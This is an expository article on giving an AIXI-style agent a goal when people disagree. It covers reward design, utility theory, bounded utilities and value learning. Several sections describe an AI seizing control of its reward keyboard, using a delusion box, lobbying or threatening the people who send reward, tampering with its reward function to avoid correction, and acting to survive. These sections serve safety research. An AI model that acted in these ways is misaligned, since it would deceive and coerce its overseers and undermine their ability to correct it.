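# Specifying the utility function of an AIXI-style agent when people disagree about values

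## What AIXI is and where its goal comes from

AIXI is a mathematical model of an artificial agent that learns to act in any environment a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as an idealised limit, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places it at the far end of its scale of machine intelligence.

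The definition of AIXI fully specifies how the agent learns and plans but leaves its goal almost entirely open. The agent maximises a numerical reward it receives from outside, so somebody has to decide what earns a high reward, and people disagree about that. Anyone who wants to give such an agent a goal on behalf of many people therefore has to decide what kind of object the goal is, how the agent learns what each person values, how to combine conflicting values, and how to protect the result from tampering.

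### Actions, percepts and the universal mixture

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $t$ the agent outputs an action $a_t$, such as a motor command, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. Each percept has two parts: an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, a single number. Rewards can be rare. In a chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$, and AIXI remembers all of it. A policy is a rule that assigns a next action to every possible history.

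AIXI does not know which environment it is in. Its prior belief is the universal mixture, a weighted sum over all computable environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

For an environment $\nu$, $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability of receiving the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. $K(\nu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description starts with weight 1/1024, one with a 20-bit description starts with about a millionth, and every computable environment starts with some weight above zero. AIXI learns only by reweighting environments as percepts come in, so that those in which the percepts were improbable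 lose weight relative to the rest.

### How AIXI picks an action

For an agent that lives for $m$ cycles, the choice in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the weight of one complete history under the mixture, and the bracket contains the reward still to come in that history. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each "max" selects the best action at that point. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees $e_k$ before choosing $a_{k+1}$, so its plan can depend on what it has seen. "Arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum.

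In a toy example with two cycles, the agent can press a left or a right lever, and only two environments are possible.

| Environment | Description length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the agent presses left first, it receives 0.4 in either environment and learns nothing. In the second cycle, left is worth 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15 and right is worth 1 × 1/8 = 0.125, so it presses left again, and the plan totals 0.30. If the agent presses right first, the reward tells it which environment it is in. A reward of 0 means A, so it switches to left and collects 0.4 in all, which contributes 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10. A reward of 1 means B, so it presses right again and collects 2 in all, which contributes 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. This plan totals 0.35, more than the 0.30 from starting with left, so AIXI presses right first.

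In the first cycle alone, right has a lower expected reward, 1/3 against 0.4. AIXI chooses it because what it learns is useful in the second cycle. The designer adds no separate bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI explores exactly to the extent that it expects the information to raise its total reward.

### The reward is an input

The theory does not determine the payoffs in that table. If the two columns were swapped, AIXI would press left first, with the same formula and the same prior. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his introduction to the model, Hutter (2003) explains that the percept includes a reward because humans will be the environment the agent deals with and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", but he does not discuss who "we" are.

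Hutter observes that, outside special cases, designers know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance, and he offers AIXI as a solution to both problems. AIXI treats the unknown rule for rewards as part of the unknown environment, so the agent learns it from the history like everything else. This works only once a rule exists. Hutter's few remarks on how to set one up are about training. He suggests beginning with simple tasks and rewarding roughly the better half of the agent's outputs.

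In the 2012 survey, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, and suggests that its reward combine its own "well-being", such as battery level and the condition of its body parts, with reward and punishment from some "teacher(s)". If two teachers disagree, the robot still receives one number per cycle, so whoever builds the wiring settles the dispute by choosing how to combine their signals. Suppose Ana gives 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, Ben does the reverse, and the wiring takes the average. Both levers then give a reward of 0.5, and AIXI has no preference between them. If the wiring gives Ana's signal double weight, the left lever earns 2/3 and the right 1/3, so AIXI chooses the left lever, as Ana wants.

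AIXI would also learn about the wiring as part of its environment, including any ways to influence it. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviours to investigate before anyone releases such a robot. Either behaviour would be a form of wireheading, which means gaining reward by altering the signal instead of doing what people wanted.

### Utility functions and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

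A utility function assigns a number to each history, or to each course the world might take. One example is total reward, the sum of the reward entries in the history. Another is the number of days on which, according to the observations, a thermometer stayed between 18 and 22 degrees. AIXI as first defined can maximise the thermometer count only if somebody turns it into a reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from this limitation of the standard model, which describes only agents that maximise an external reward signal.

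People can have utility functions too, in the sense that economists give the term. The function then summarises what a person prefers, and it need not measure pleasure or anything else in the head. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 when such a summary exists. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four conditions:

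- The person can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed (completeness).
- If she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N (transitivity).
- If she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M (continuity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how she ranks them (independence).

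A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. Someone whose preferences are circular, or who cannot rank some pairs, has no such function.

The theorem also shows how far a person's preferences determine $u$. If $u$ represents them, so does $u'=c\,u+d$ for any positive $c$ and any $d$, and no other function does. Suppose Ana would most like a valley to hold farms, next a nature reserve, and least of all a reservoir, and that getting the reserve for certain is exactly as good to her as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of farms and a 30 per cent chance of the reservoir. Then 1, 0.7 and 0 represent her preferences, and so do 10, 4 and −10, since 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. All the functions that represent her preferences have the same ratios of differences, so the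 reserve always lies seven tenths of the way from her worst outcome to her best. Her choices do not determine the zero point or the size of the unit, so adding Ana's numbers to Ben's requires some further basis for comparing the two people.

For an agent like AIXI, this freedom applies to the utility of a whole history, not to each reward separately. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 ends the interaction with probability one half each time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. A reward in cycle $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing 1 then has value 1 and always choosing 2 has value 2/3, so the agent prefers always choosing 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the rewards to −2 and −1 and the values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers the policy that will probably end its existence soon. The subtraction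 changed the agent's goal because it took more from the totals of longer histories.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Disagreements between two people about what an agent should do can have different causes. For example, Ana might support a proposal to dam a valley while Ben opposes it.

Ana and Ben may disagree over ends. Ana wants irrigated farmland and Ben wants a wild river, and both would keep their positions even if they agreed on every consequence of the dam. In AIXI's formula, this is a dispute about the term in brackets, which is the quantity the agent maximises.

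Ana and Ben may instead want the same things but disagree about the facts. Suppose both assign a utility of 10 to a working dam, −90 to a dam that bursts, and 0 to no dam. Ana thinks the chance of a burst is 5 per cent, so she calculates an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 and favours building the dam. Ben thinks the chance is 20 per cent, so he calculates 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 and opposes it. Such disagreements are about the weights on environments, and more evidence can shrink them.

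Third, Ana and Ben may disagree about how much the future counts. Suppose the dam costs 20 now and brings a benefit of 100 in fifty years. At Ana's discount rate of 1 per cent a year, that benefit is worth about 61 today, so she builds the dam. Ben's rate is 5 per cent, which makes the benefit worth about 9, so he does not build it. AIXI also needs a setting for how much the future counts, either the lifetime $m$ or a discount on later rewards. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only nontrivial dependence left in the model, and Genewein and colleagues say that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a fixed end.

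Finally, they may disagree over whether to count only the people of the valley or also those downstream across a border, people not yet born, and the fish. The formula has no term for this choice. Somebody draws up the list of principals, the people on whose behalf the agent acts, before there is a utility function to maximise.

Ben's vote against the dam fits all four explanations. If an agent assumes the vote shows what he ultimately values, it may keep protecting the river for him even if he was only worried about the concrete.

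### Why study goals on an agent that cannot exist

AIXI is harder to compute than Hutter first thought. The 2012 survey describes it as limit-computable, meaning that some program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no program can do this for AIXI itself, although a program can do it for a version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best.

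The argument for using AIXI anyway is that it isolates the goal as a source of failure. When a real system does something bad, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a poor model of the world, weak planning or a wrong objective. AIXI has unlimited computation and considers every computable hypothesis. If it correctly foresees the result of its action and the result is still bad, the goal is at fault. The Alignment Forum entry *unbounded analysis* also argues that a problem nobody can solve with infinite computing power certainly can't be solved with less. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly by working through every combination of moves. Such a machine wins whatever game its rules define, so an error in the rules would show up at once in its play.

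The argument has two weak points. One is that AIXI stands outside its world. Its hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the agent as made of "a different sort of stuff" from its surroundings. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and the model can hide faults in a goal that arise from this, such as faults in how the agent values changes to its own program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with whole universes that include the agent, which must therefore also predict its own actions. Two identical agents of this kind can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where standard reasoning, which treats the agent as separate from its environment, leads to betrayal. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference in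 behaviour does not come from the goal. Nor does it come from a lack of computing power.

The other weak point is the prior, because the weights depend on description lengths, which vary with the reference computer. If environment B in the lever example took 5 bits instead of 3, starting with left would total 0.225 and starting with right 0.1625. AIXI would then press left twice and never find out whether right gives a reward of 1. In pure prediction, the choice of computer changes the number of errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

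"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish. The prior takes the ordinary mixture of environments and adds, with a large weight, an environment that behaves like that mixture while the agent follows the policy but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Both predict the same percepts while the agent follows the policy, so its experience never counts as evidence against the added environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the weight set for a threshold of 0.1, the agent stays about 91 per cent sure that deviating means reward 0 forever, so it expects at most 0.091 from any deviation. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the ordinary mixture gives the policy an expected value above 0.1, even if another course would actually give a value close to 1. The prior is still universal,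 because it gives every computable environment some weight.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which must be judged together with a choice of reference computer. They note that extra exploration can ease the problem, and nobody would build the dogmatic prior by accident. Still, two AIXI agents with the same utility function but different priors can behave in opposite ways, so a comparison between goals is fair only if the prior stays the same. People who disagree about facts may also disagree about which prior to use.

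## Replacing the reward signal with a utility function

Even with a sensible prior, AIXI can fail because its reward arrives through a physical channel that it can learn to control. One remedy is to replace the reward signal with a utility function. This function can assign utility to either the agent's history or the state of the outside world, and the two versions fail in different ways.

### Why a capable agent seizes its reward

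In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) derive wireheading from the definition of AIXI, without assuming any malfunction. Suppose a person sends each reward by pressing a key on a computer. One hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is that the reward depends on which key is pressed. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the agent's beliefs. A rival hypothesis, such as "good work earns reward", predicts less accurately whenever the person overlooks good work or rewards bad work. If AIXI can then find a plan that gives it lasting control of the keyboard, that plan has a higher expected reward than honest work, so AIXI carries it out.

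In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) trace the problem to ambiguous evidence. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what it is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, calculate when an agent would give in to the temptation. They add a "delusion box" to the environment, a device that lets the agent rewrite its percepts before they arrive. In every cycle the agent submits an ordinary action together with a small program, and the box applies the program to whatever the environment sends. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\bar r$ be the average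 reward the agent expects if there is a box and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least $P\times 1$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)\times 1$, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The first quantity exceeds the second when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 by honest work uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 uses it once it is 91 per cent sure. If the box is real, exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary, so only an agent that already receives perfect rewards has nothing to gain from using the box.

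*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same gap as one between an inner reward, which reflects the true situation, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. If the agent alters its sensor to always report 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, describes wireheading as almost by definition the rational course for an agent that wants to maximise rewards.

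Ring and Orseau then give the box to agents that have no reward signal. A goal-seeking agent, whose utility function checks its observations for a sign of success, programs the box to produce that sign. An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Of the four types they consider, only a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave its percepts alone, because it can learn nothing new from the box. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the best reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive, because once it has permanently set the box to give a reward of 1, only the loss of its own program can lower its reward. They argue for these results but prove only some of the steps.

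### Reward from a divided committee

Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, imagines a man, Bob, who presses the reward button. A sufficiently capable agent will notice that it can threaten or deceive Bob, or get someone else to replace him. If a committee whose members disagree controls the button instead, the agent has several people to influence.

Suppose five members vote in each cycle on whether the agent earns 1 or 0. Two always approve of work on the dam, two always reject it, and the fifth, Cleo, approves 60 per cent of the time. Over ten cycles, steady work on the dam earns 6 on average. The agent could instead spend the first cycle lobbying Cleo, which earns nothing but has an 80 per cent chance of winning her vote for good. Success brings 9 over the remaining cycles and failure brings 5.4. Lobbying therefore earns 8.28 on average, so the agent chooses it.

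Changing the voting rule changes whom the agent lobbies. If the reward is the share of members who approve, steady work earns 0.52 per cycle, or 5.2 in total. Lobbying Cleo raises the total only to about 5.26. Lobbying a firm opponent, with the same effort and chance of success, raises it to 6.12, because success turns a certain no into a certain yes.

In both cases the committee's rule settles the dispute about the dam before anything reaches the agent. The agent may observe the votes, but it uses them only to predict rewards. Disagreement also makes the delusion box more attractive. If Ana and Ben send opposite signals and the wiring averages them, honest work never earns more than 0.5, and the agent turns to the box at a probability of two thirds. If they agreed and honest work earned 0.9, the agent would not turn to the box until the probability reached 91 per cent.

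A committee that can amend its own rules gives the agent another way to manipulate its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes interference with the program that computes the reward from "feedback tampering", in which the agent influences how people train or update that program. In one hypothetical case, people want an agent to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, and the agent finds that it can get more reward by changing the reward function and avoiding correction.

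A designer can instead keep the reward signal and restrict the agent's reach. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter design an agent that runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward of the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, so anything the agent causes outside comes too late to affect its reward, and it has no incentive to take over the outside world. The agent can influence the operator, though, and someone still has to decide what the operator should reward. If people disagree about an irrigation plan whose results will take decades to appear, the operator can reward only how good the plan looks.

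### Utility functions over histories

The other remedy is to take the reward out of the percept and replace the bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ in AIXI's formula with a function $u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)$ of the whole history. Designers can still express any reward scheme by letting $u$ add up the entries that used to be rewards. Heinisch points out that they must know the function before the agent starts, which makes their task strictly harder than specifying rewards, but argues that the approach is also strictly safer. Ana and Ben would have to agree on $u$ in advance, and afterwards the agent would have no committee to lobby.

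They also lose the chance to correct a mistake. Heinisch examines a compromise in which a screen shows the agent its current goal and the display can change. Suppose Ana and Ben control the screen in alternate years.

- An agent that pursues today's goal as if it would never change starts a dam in Ana's year and demolishes it in Ben's.
- An agent that adds up each year's utility, as measured by that year's goal, can plan for the change, but it gains by bringing about goals that are easy to satisfy.
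- An agent that judges everything by the last goal on the screen wants control of the final display.

Heinisch tests these agents with the Simpleton Gambit, a deal that offers maximal utility in exchange for becoming a program that repeats one default action forever. The third agent always accepts. The second accepts when the later gain outweighs what it gives up now. The first does not make this trade-off, but it makes plans that it predictably abandons, as with its half-built dams.

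### When no policy is best

Wyeth and Hutter give the first rigorous treatment of general utility functions for AIXI. Their utility function $u$ assigns a number to every infinite history, and also to every finite one in case the interaction stops. Allowing infinite histories means there may be no best policy.

In their example, the agent can wait or act, and only the first time it acts counts. Acting at step $t$ gives a utility of $1-1/t$, and never acting gives 0.

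| First acts at step | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |

Whichever step the agent chooses, the next one is better. A fund for restoring the valley has the same structure if it grows towards a ceiling for as long as nobody spends it. Mennen (2012) gave an earlier version of the example in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* and showed that a maximiser waits for ever and ends with a utility of 0, because at every step waiting keeps open the chance of a utility closer to 1.

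The utilities in this example all lie between 0 and 1, so bounding utility does not prevent the problem. Wyeth and Hutter also require $u$ to be continuous, which means that for any infinite history, the utilities of all histories sharing its first $n$ steps approach its own utility as $n$ grows. The distant future therefore has to matter less and less. A count of comfortable days in which day $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$ is continuous, since everything after day 10 can change the total by at most $2^{-10}$, about a thousandth. The utility function in the waiting example is not continuous, because among the histories that begin with a million waits, one has a utility of 0 and others have utilities close to 1, and the same is true after a billion.

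If $u$ is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, a best policy exists. One can also exist when $u$ is discontinuous. Suppose Ben gives 1 to every history in which the river runs free forever and 0 to all others. His function is discontinuous because, however long the river has run free, it could still be dammed later. Yet if the agent is the only one who could build a dam, the best policy is never to build one. When $u$ is not continuous, Mennen suggests that the agent choose a small margin at the start, pick any policy that comes within that margin of the best achievable value, and follow it permanently. In the waiting example, an agent with a margin of 0.01 could commit to acting at step 101.

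### When the percepts run out

A history can also stop for a technical reason. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some programs run forever without producing another percept. No algorithm can filter out all of these programs, so they stay in the mixture, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Anyone who generalises AIXI's utility function has to decide how to interpret the missing probability.

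Suppose the mixture gives probability 0.5 to a future worth 10 and 0.3 to a future worth 4, leaving 0.2 unassigned. On the usual reading, the unassigned 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies. The designer must then choose a utility for the history ending here, and if that utility is 0, the expected utility is 6.2. Wyeth and Hutter propose reading the 0.2 as ignorance. Something will happen, but the agent has no information about how to spread the 0.2 over the possibilities. They assign it to the worst one, which gives 6.2 + 0.2 × 4 = 7. A third option is to rescale the known probabilities so they sum to 1, which gives 7.75.

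The choice of reading can reverse what the agent does. In the perilous environment, action 2 gives double the reward but ends the interaction half the time. The earlier values of 1 and 2/3 come from the death reading, under which the agent played safe. Under the ignorance reading, the worst case after an ending is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, because the environment has no lower reward. Always choosing 2 therefore brings at least 1 in every cycle, worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 in each cycle the agent reaches, worth 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The total of 4/3 is higher than the 1 from playing safe, so the agent takes the risk.

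| Reading of the missing probability | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, after subtracting 3 from every reward | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, after subtracting 3 from every reward | −2 | −5/3 |

Subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the agent's choice under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, both values fall by 3 and the choice stays the same, as it would for a person whose preferences fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But the ignorance reading depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list includes 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 and the value of always choosing 2 drops back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives that reward.

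Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability coincides with a chance of death, and they say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Under the death reading, people choosing a goal can at least say whether they care what happens after the machine breaks down. Ana and Ben both care what happens to the valley after that point, so a function that counts everything after it as 0 would misrepresent them both.

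### Why utility needs a ceiling

Some people's values have no upper limit. For example, someone may think that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that an agent with a prior like AIXI's cannot use an unbounded utility function if the function depends on percepts and a program can find percept sequences of ever higher utility.

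The proof compares the size of the payoffs with the weights of the environments. For any target number, a program can search for a percept sequence whose utility exceeds it, and some computable environment delivers that sequence whatever the agent does. The environment's weight shrinks with the length of its description, but a short description can specify an enormous number. A 300-bit program has a prior weight of about $10^{-90}$, and 300 bits can be enough to specify a payoff far larger than $10^{90}$. De Blanc formalizes this with a function $B(n)$, the largest output of any of the first $n$ programs that halt. $B(n)$ exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, including the rate at which the weights shrink.

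Environments that yield $B(n)$ therefore add infinitely many terms of at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum has no finite value. More experience does not fix this, because the construction works with environments that agree with everything the agent has seen so far. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility is undefined. The agent cannot compare two policies in either case.

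De Blanc lists four ways to avoid undefined expected utilities: use a utility function that depends on something other than percepts, use an uncomputable utility function, consider fewer hypotheses, or use a bounded utility function. Bounding the utility function is the simplest, and any continuous utility function is already bounded if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts.

A utility function with an upper bound misrepresents people who value something without limit. Suppose Ben thinks the value of the river rises in proportion to its fish, and the designer replaces this with $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of fish in thousands. A million fish then score 0.9990 and two million score 0.9995. If a gamble would either double a stock of one million or kill every fish, Ben would accept any risk of disaster below one half, but the agent would refuse if the risk were above about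 1 in 2,000. A different bounded function would change the agent's threshold, and people who agree that more fish are better can still disagree about which function to use.

Heinisch mentions a man who assigned infinite negative utility to every moment when he is not alive. To accommodate such values, Heinisch suggests drawing utilities from the Levi-Civita field, a number system that contains infinite and infinitely small quantities and that computers can approximate. The agent could then rank outcomes with infinite utilities. If it added up several people's utilities, however, the man's infinite term would outweigh everyone else's finite ones.

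### Utility functions over the world

De Blanc calls the dependence on percepts perhaps the most questionable assumption in the proof. It is like assuming that a person cares about how family and friends appear to them, and not about the family and friends themselves. It also allows wireheading. Suppose Ben's utility function rewards high readings on a river gauge. Releasing water from upstream gives a high reading with a probability of 90 per cent, while using a pump to recirculate a little water past the gauge gives one for certain, even if the rest of the river is dry. An agent that judges only its percepts would build the pump because it makes a high reading more likely.

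A utility function over full histories also takes the agent's actions as input, so the designer could penalise the pump. Mennen replies that the agent would exploit any flaw in the list of forbidden actions, so the list would have to be perfect.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, choosing the program that best combines simplicity with agreement with the evidence. It then evaluates the states of that model:

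$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $q_0$ is the model, and $z$ is one possible sequence of hidden states in the model, such as the true flow of the river over time. The agent weights the utility of each sequence by its probability given the history. The pump then has low expected utility, because the model predicts a high reading and a dry river, and the utility function depends on the river's flow.

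Hibbard tests the idea on two small environments. In the second, the agent directly observes a variable that is randomly set to true or false every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 when its previous action correctly guessed the variable and 0 otherwise. It can also overwrite its own observation. If it doesn't, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the observation permanently, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to.

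The result is encouraging but narrow. Hibbard says that the evidence consists of examples and is not a proof for a broad class of agents. In both examples the agent scores by matching its action to a variable in the environment, so information is directly useful to it, which would not be true for every goal. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, further observation has no value to it. Hibbard does prove one broader result, that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment has no access to its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement.

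Mennen keeps all the hypotheses instead of choosing one. In AIXI's formula, each history has a weight that sums over the programs that would produce it. Mennen moves the utility function inside that sum, where it can examine the program $q$ as well as the actions:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}\;U(q,a_{1:m})$$

Here $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$, and the sum includes every program that outputs the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when given the actions $a_{1:m}$. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in that world, including what the agent doesn't observe, so $U$ can give a low value to a world where the river is dry even if the gauge shows a perfect reading.

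The two versions can lead to different decisions about the dam. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a model in which the dam holds and 40 per cent to one in which it bursts. The utilities are the same as before: 10 for a working dam, −90 for a burst and 0 for no dam. Hibbard's agent uses only the more probable model, so it builds the dam. Mennen's agent uses both models and calculates an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30, which is worse than 0, so it does not build. Hibbard's single model could include a chance of the dam bursting, but his agent would still ignore its uncertainty about which model is right.

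### Finding people's concepts in the agent's model

Mennen writes that with this change there is "no danger of the agent wireheading". $U$ must still identify what happens in each program and score how desirable it is, which is most of the difficulty. Its input is the text of an arbitrary program, and nothing in that text need be labelled "river". Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter treat their own agent's model as a black box because it need not represent the state of the world in a form people would recognise. One program might predict the gauge by simulating rain, soil and the whole valley, while another uses a compact statistical rule with no valley in it. If both predict the same readings, the agent can favour one over the other only by length.

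Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as a set of specifications. After the agent learns a model, it matches these specifications to structures in the model. For example, a function might give 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and identify him by his name, address and photographs. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and concedes that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The method also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this with a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

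A specification can also match more than one property. Suppose Ben asks for a wild river, and in all the agent's data the rivers without dams are also the rivers with native fish. Both properties fit his words. A river with a dam and a good fish channel would have only the native fish, so the algorithm's choice of property determines whether the agent builds the dam. If Ana and Ben both ask for a healthy valley, but she means the harvest and he means the number of species, a single shared specification leaves the matching algorithm to settle their dispute without either of them seeing it.

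The problem is worse for people whose concepts have no counterpart in the agent's model. Suppose Dora regards the river as an ancestor who can be honoured or insulted, but the agent's best model contains only water, rock and people. If her part of the utility function returns the same number for every possible world, it doesn't affect any choice, and the agent acts as if she were not one of its principals. The designer could instead match her specification to something the model does contain, such as her belief that the ancestor is content. The agent would then have a reason to change her belief, which is the same wireheading problem as tampering with the gauge.

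A successful match may not last either. Hibbard expects an agent in the real world to keep learning, and the structure that matches "John Smith" can change as the agent's model changes. When a new model describes the valley in entirely different terms, the algorithm has to identify the river again, and people who agreed on the first match may disagree about the second. Hibbard's later method uses learned models of people to rate possible futures, which avoids writing such specifications by hand.

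### When no hypothesis is true

All these designs rely on the agent's hypotheses, none of which can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove performance guarantees for their boxed agent by assuming that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

An agent can predict well without a true hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter describe a view on which the mixture is a practical way to pool many predictors, none of which has to be true. Such a mixture is enough for an agent that cares only about its percepts, because the agent only needs to predict them accurately. An agent with a utility function over the world also needs a hypothesis that describes the world correctly. If its best available hypothesis predicts every gauge reading correctly but is wrong about the river, the agent will choose actions based on that false description, and no reading will reveal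 the error.

Interpreting missing probability as ignorance comes from a branch of statistics that does not assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An agent using this approach replaces its single belief with a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the set. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the distributions differ only in how they fill in the probability that the mixture leaves unassigned. If all the agent's hypotheses keep making predictions but are wrong about the river, no probability is missing, and the set contains only the agent's original distribution.

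## Uncertainty about the right utility function, and why disagreement is different

A utility function written before the agent starts will probably contain mistakes. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes instead giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how evidence changes the probability of each one. Dewey calls such an agent a value learner. It can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided the designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. The method suits an agent that is unsure what one person wants, but it can go badly wrong when the pool holds the functions of several people who want different things.

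### Dewey's value learner

If we abbreviate AIXI's alternating sums and maxima, the agent's choice in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k},a_k)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ is one complete history that might follow. The first probability is the chance of $h$ if the agent takes action $a_k$ and then continues with its best plan. The second, $P(U\mid h)$, is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything that happens in $h$. The agent scores each possible history with every function in the pool and weights the scores by these probabilities.

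Suppose a drone is bringing Ana a sandwich, and she is either at home or at work. One utility function gives 1 for a delivery to her home and 0 for a delivery to her workplace, and the other does the reverse. Each starts with a probability of 0.5, so flying straight to either place has an expected utility of 0.5. The drone can instead first find out where she is, which lowers utility by 0.1. In every history where it does so, one of the functions ends with a probability of 1 and the drone delivers to the matching place. Finding out first therefore has an expected utility of 0.9.

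This works because the formula uses the probabilities the agent would have at the end of each history. If the drone judged the same plan by its present probabilities, a delivery to either place would still be worth 0.5 after it had located Ana. Locating her first would then be worth only 0.4, so the drone would not do it.

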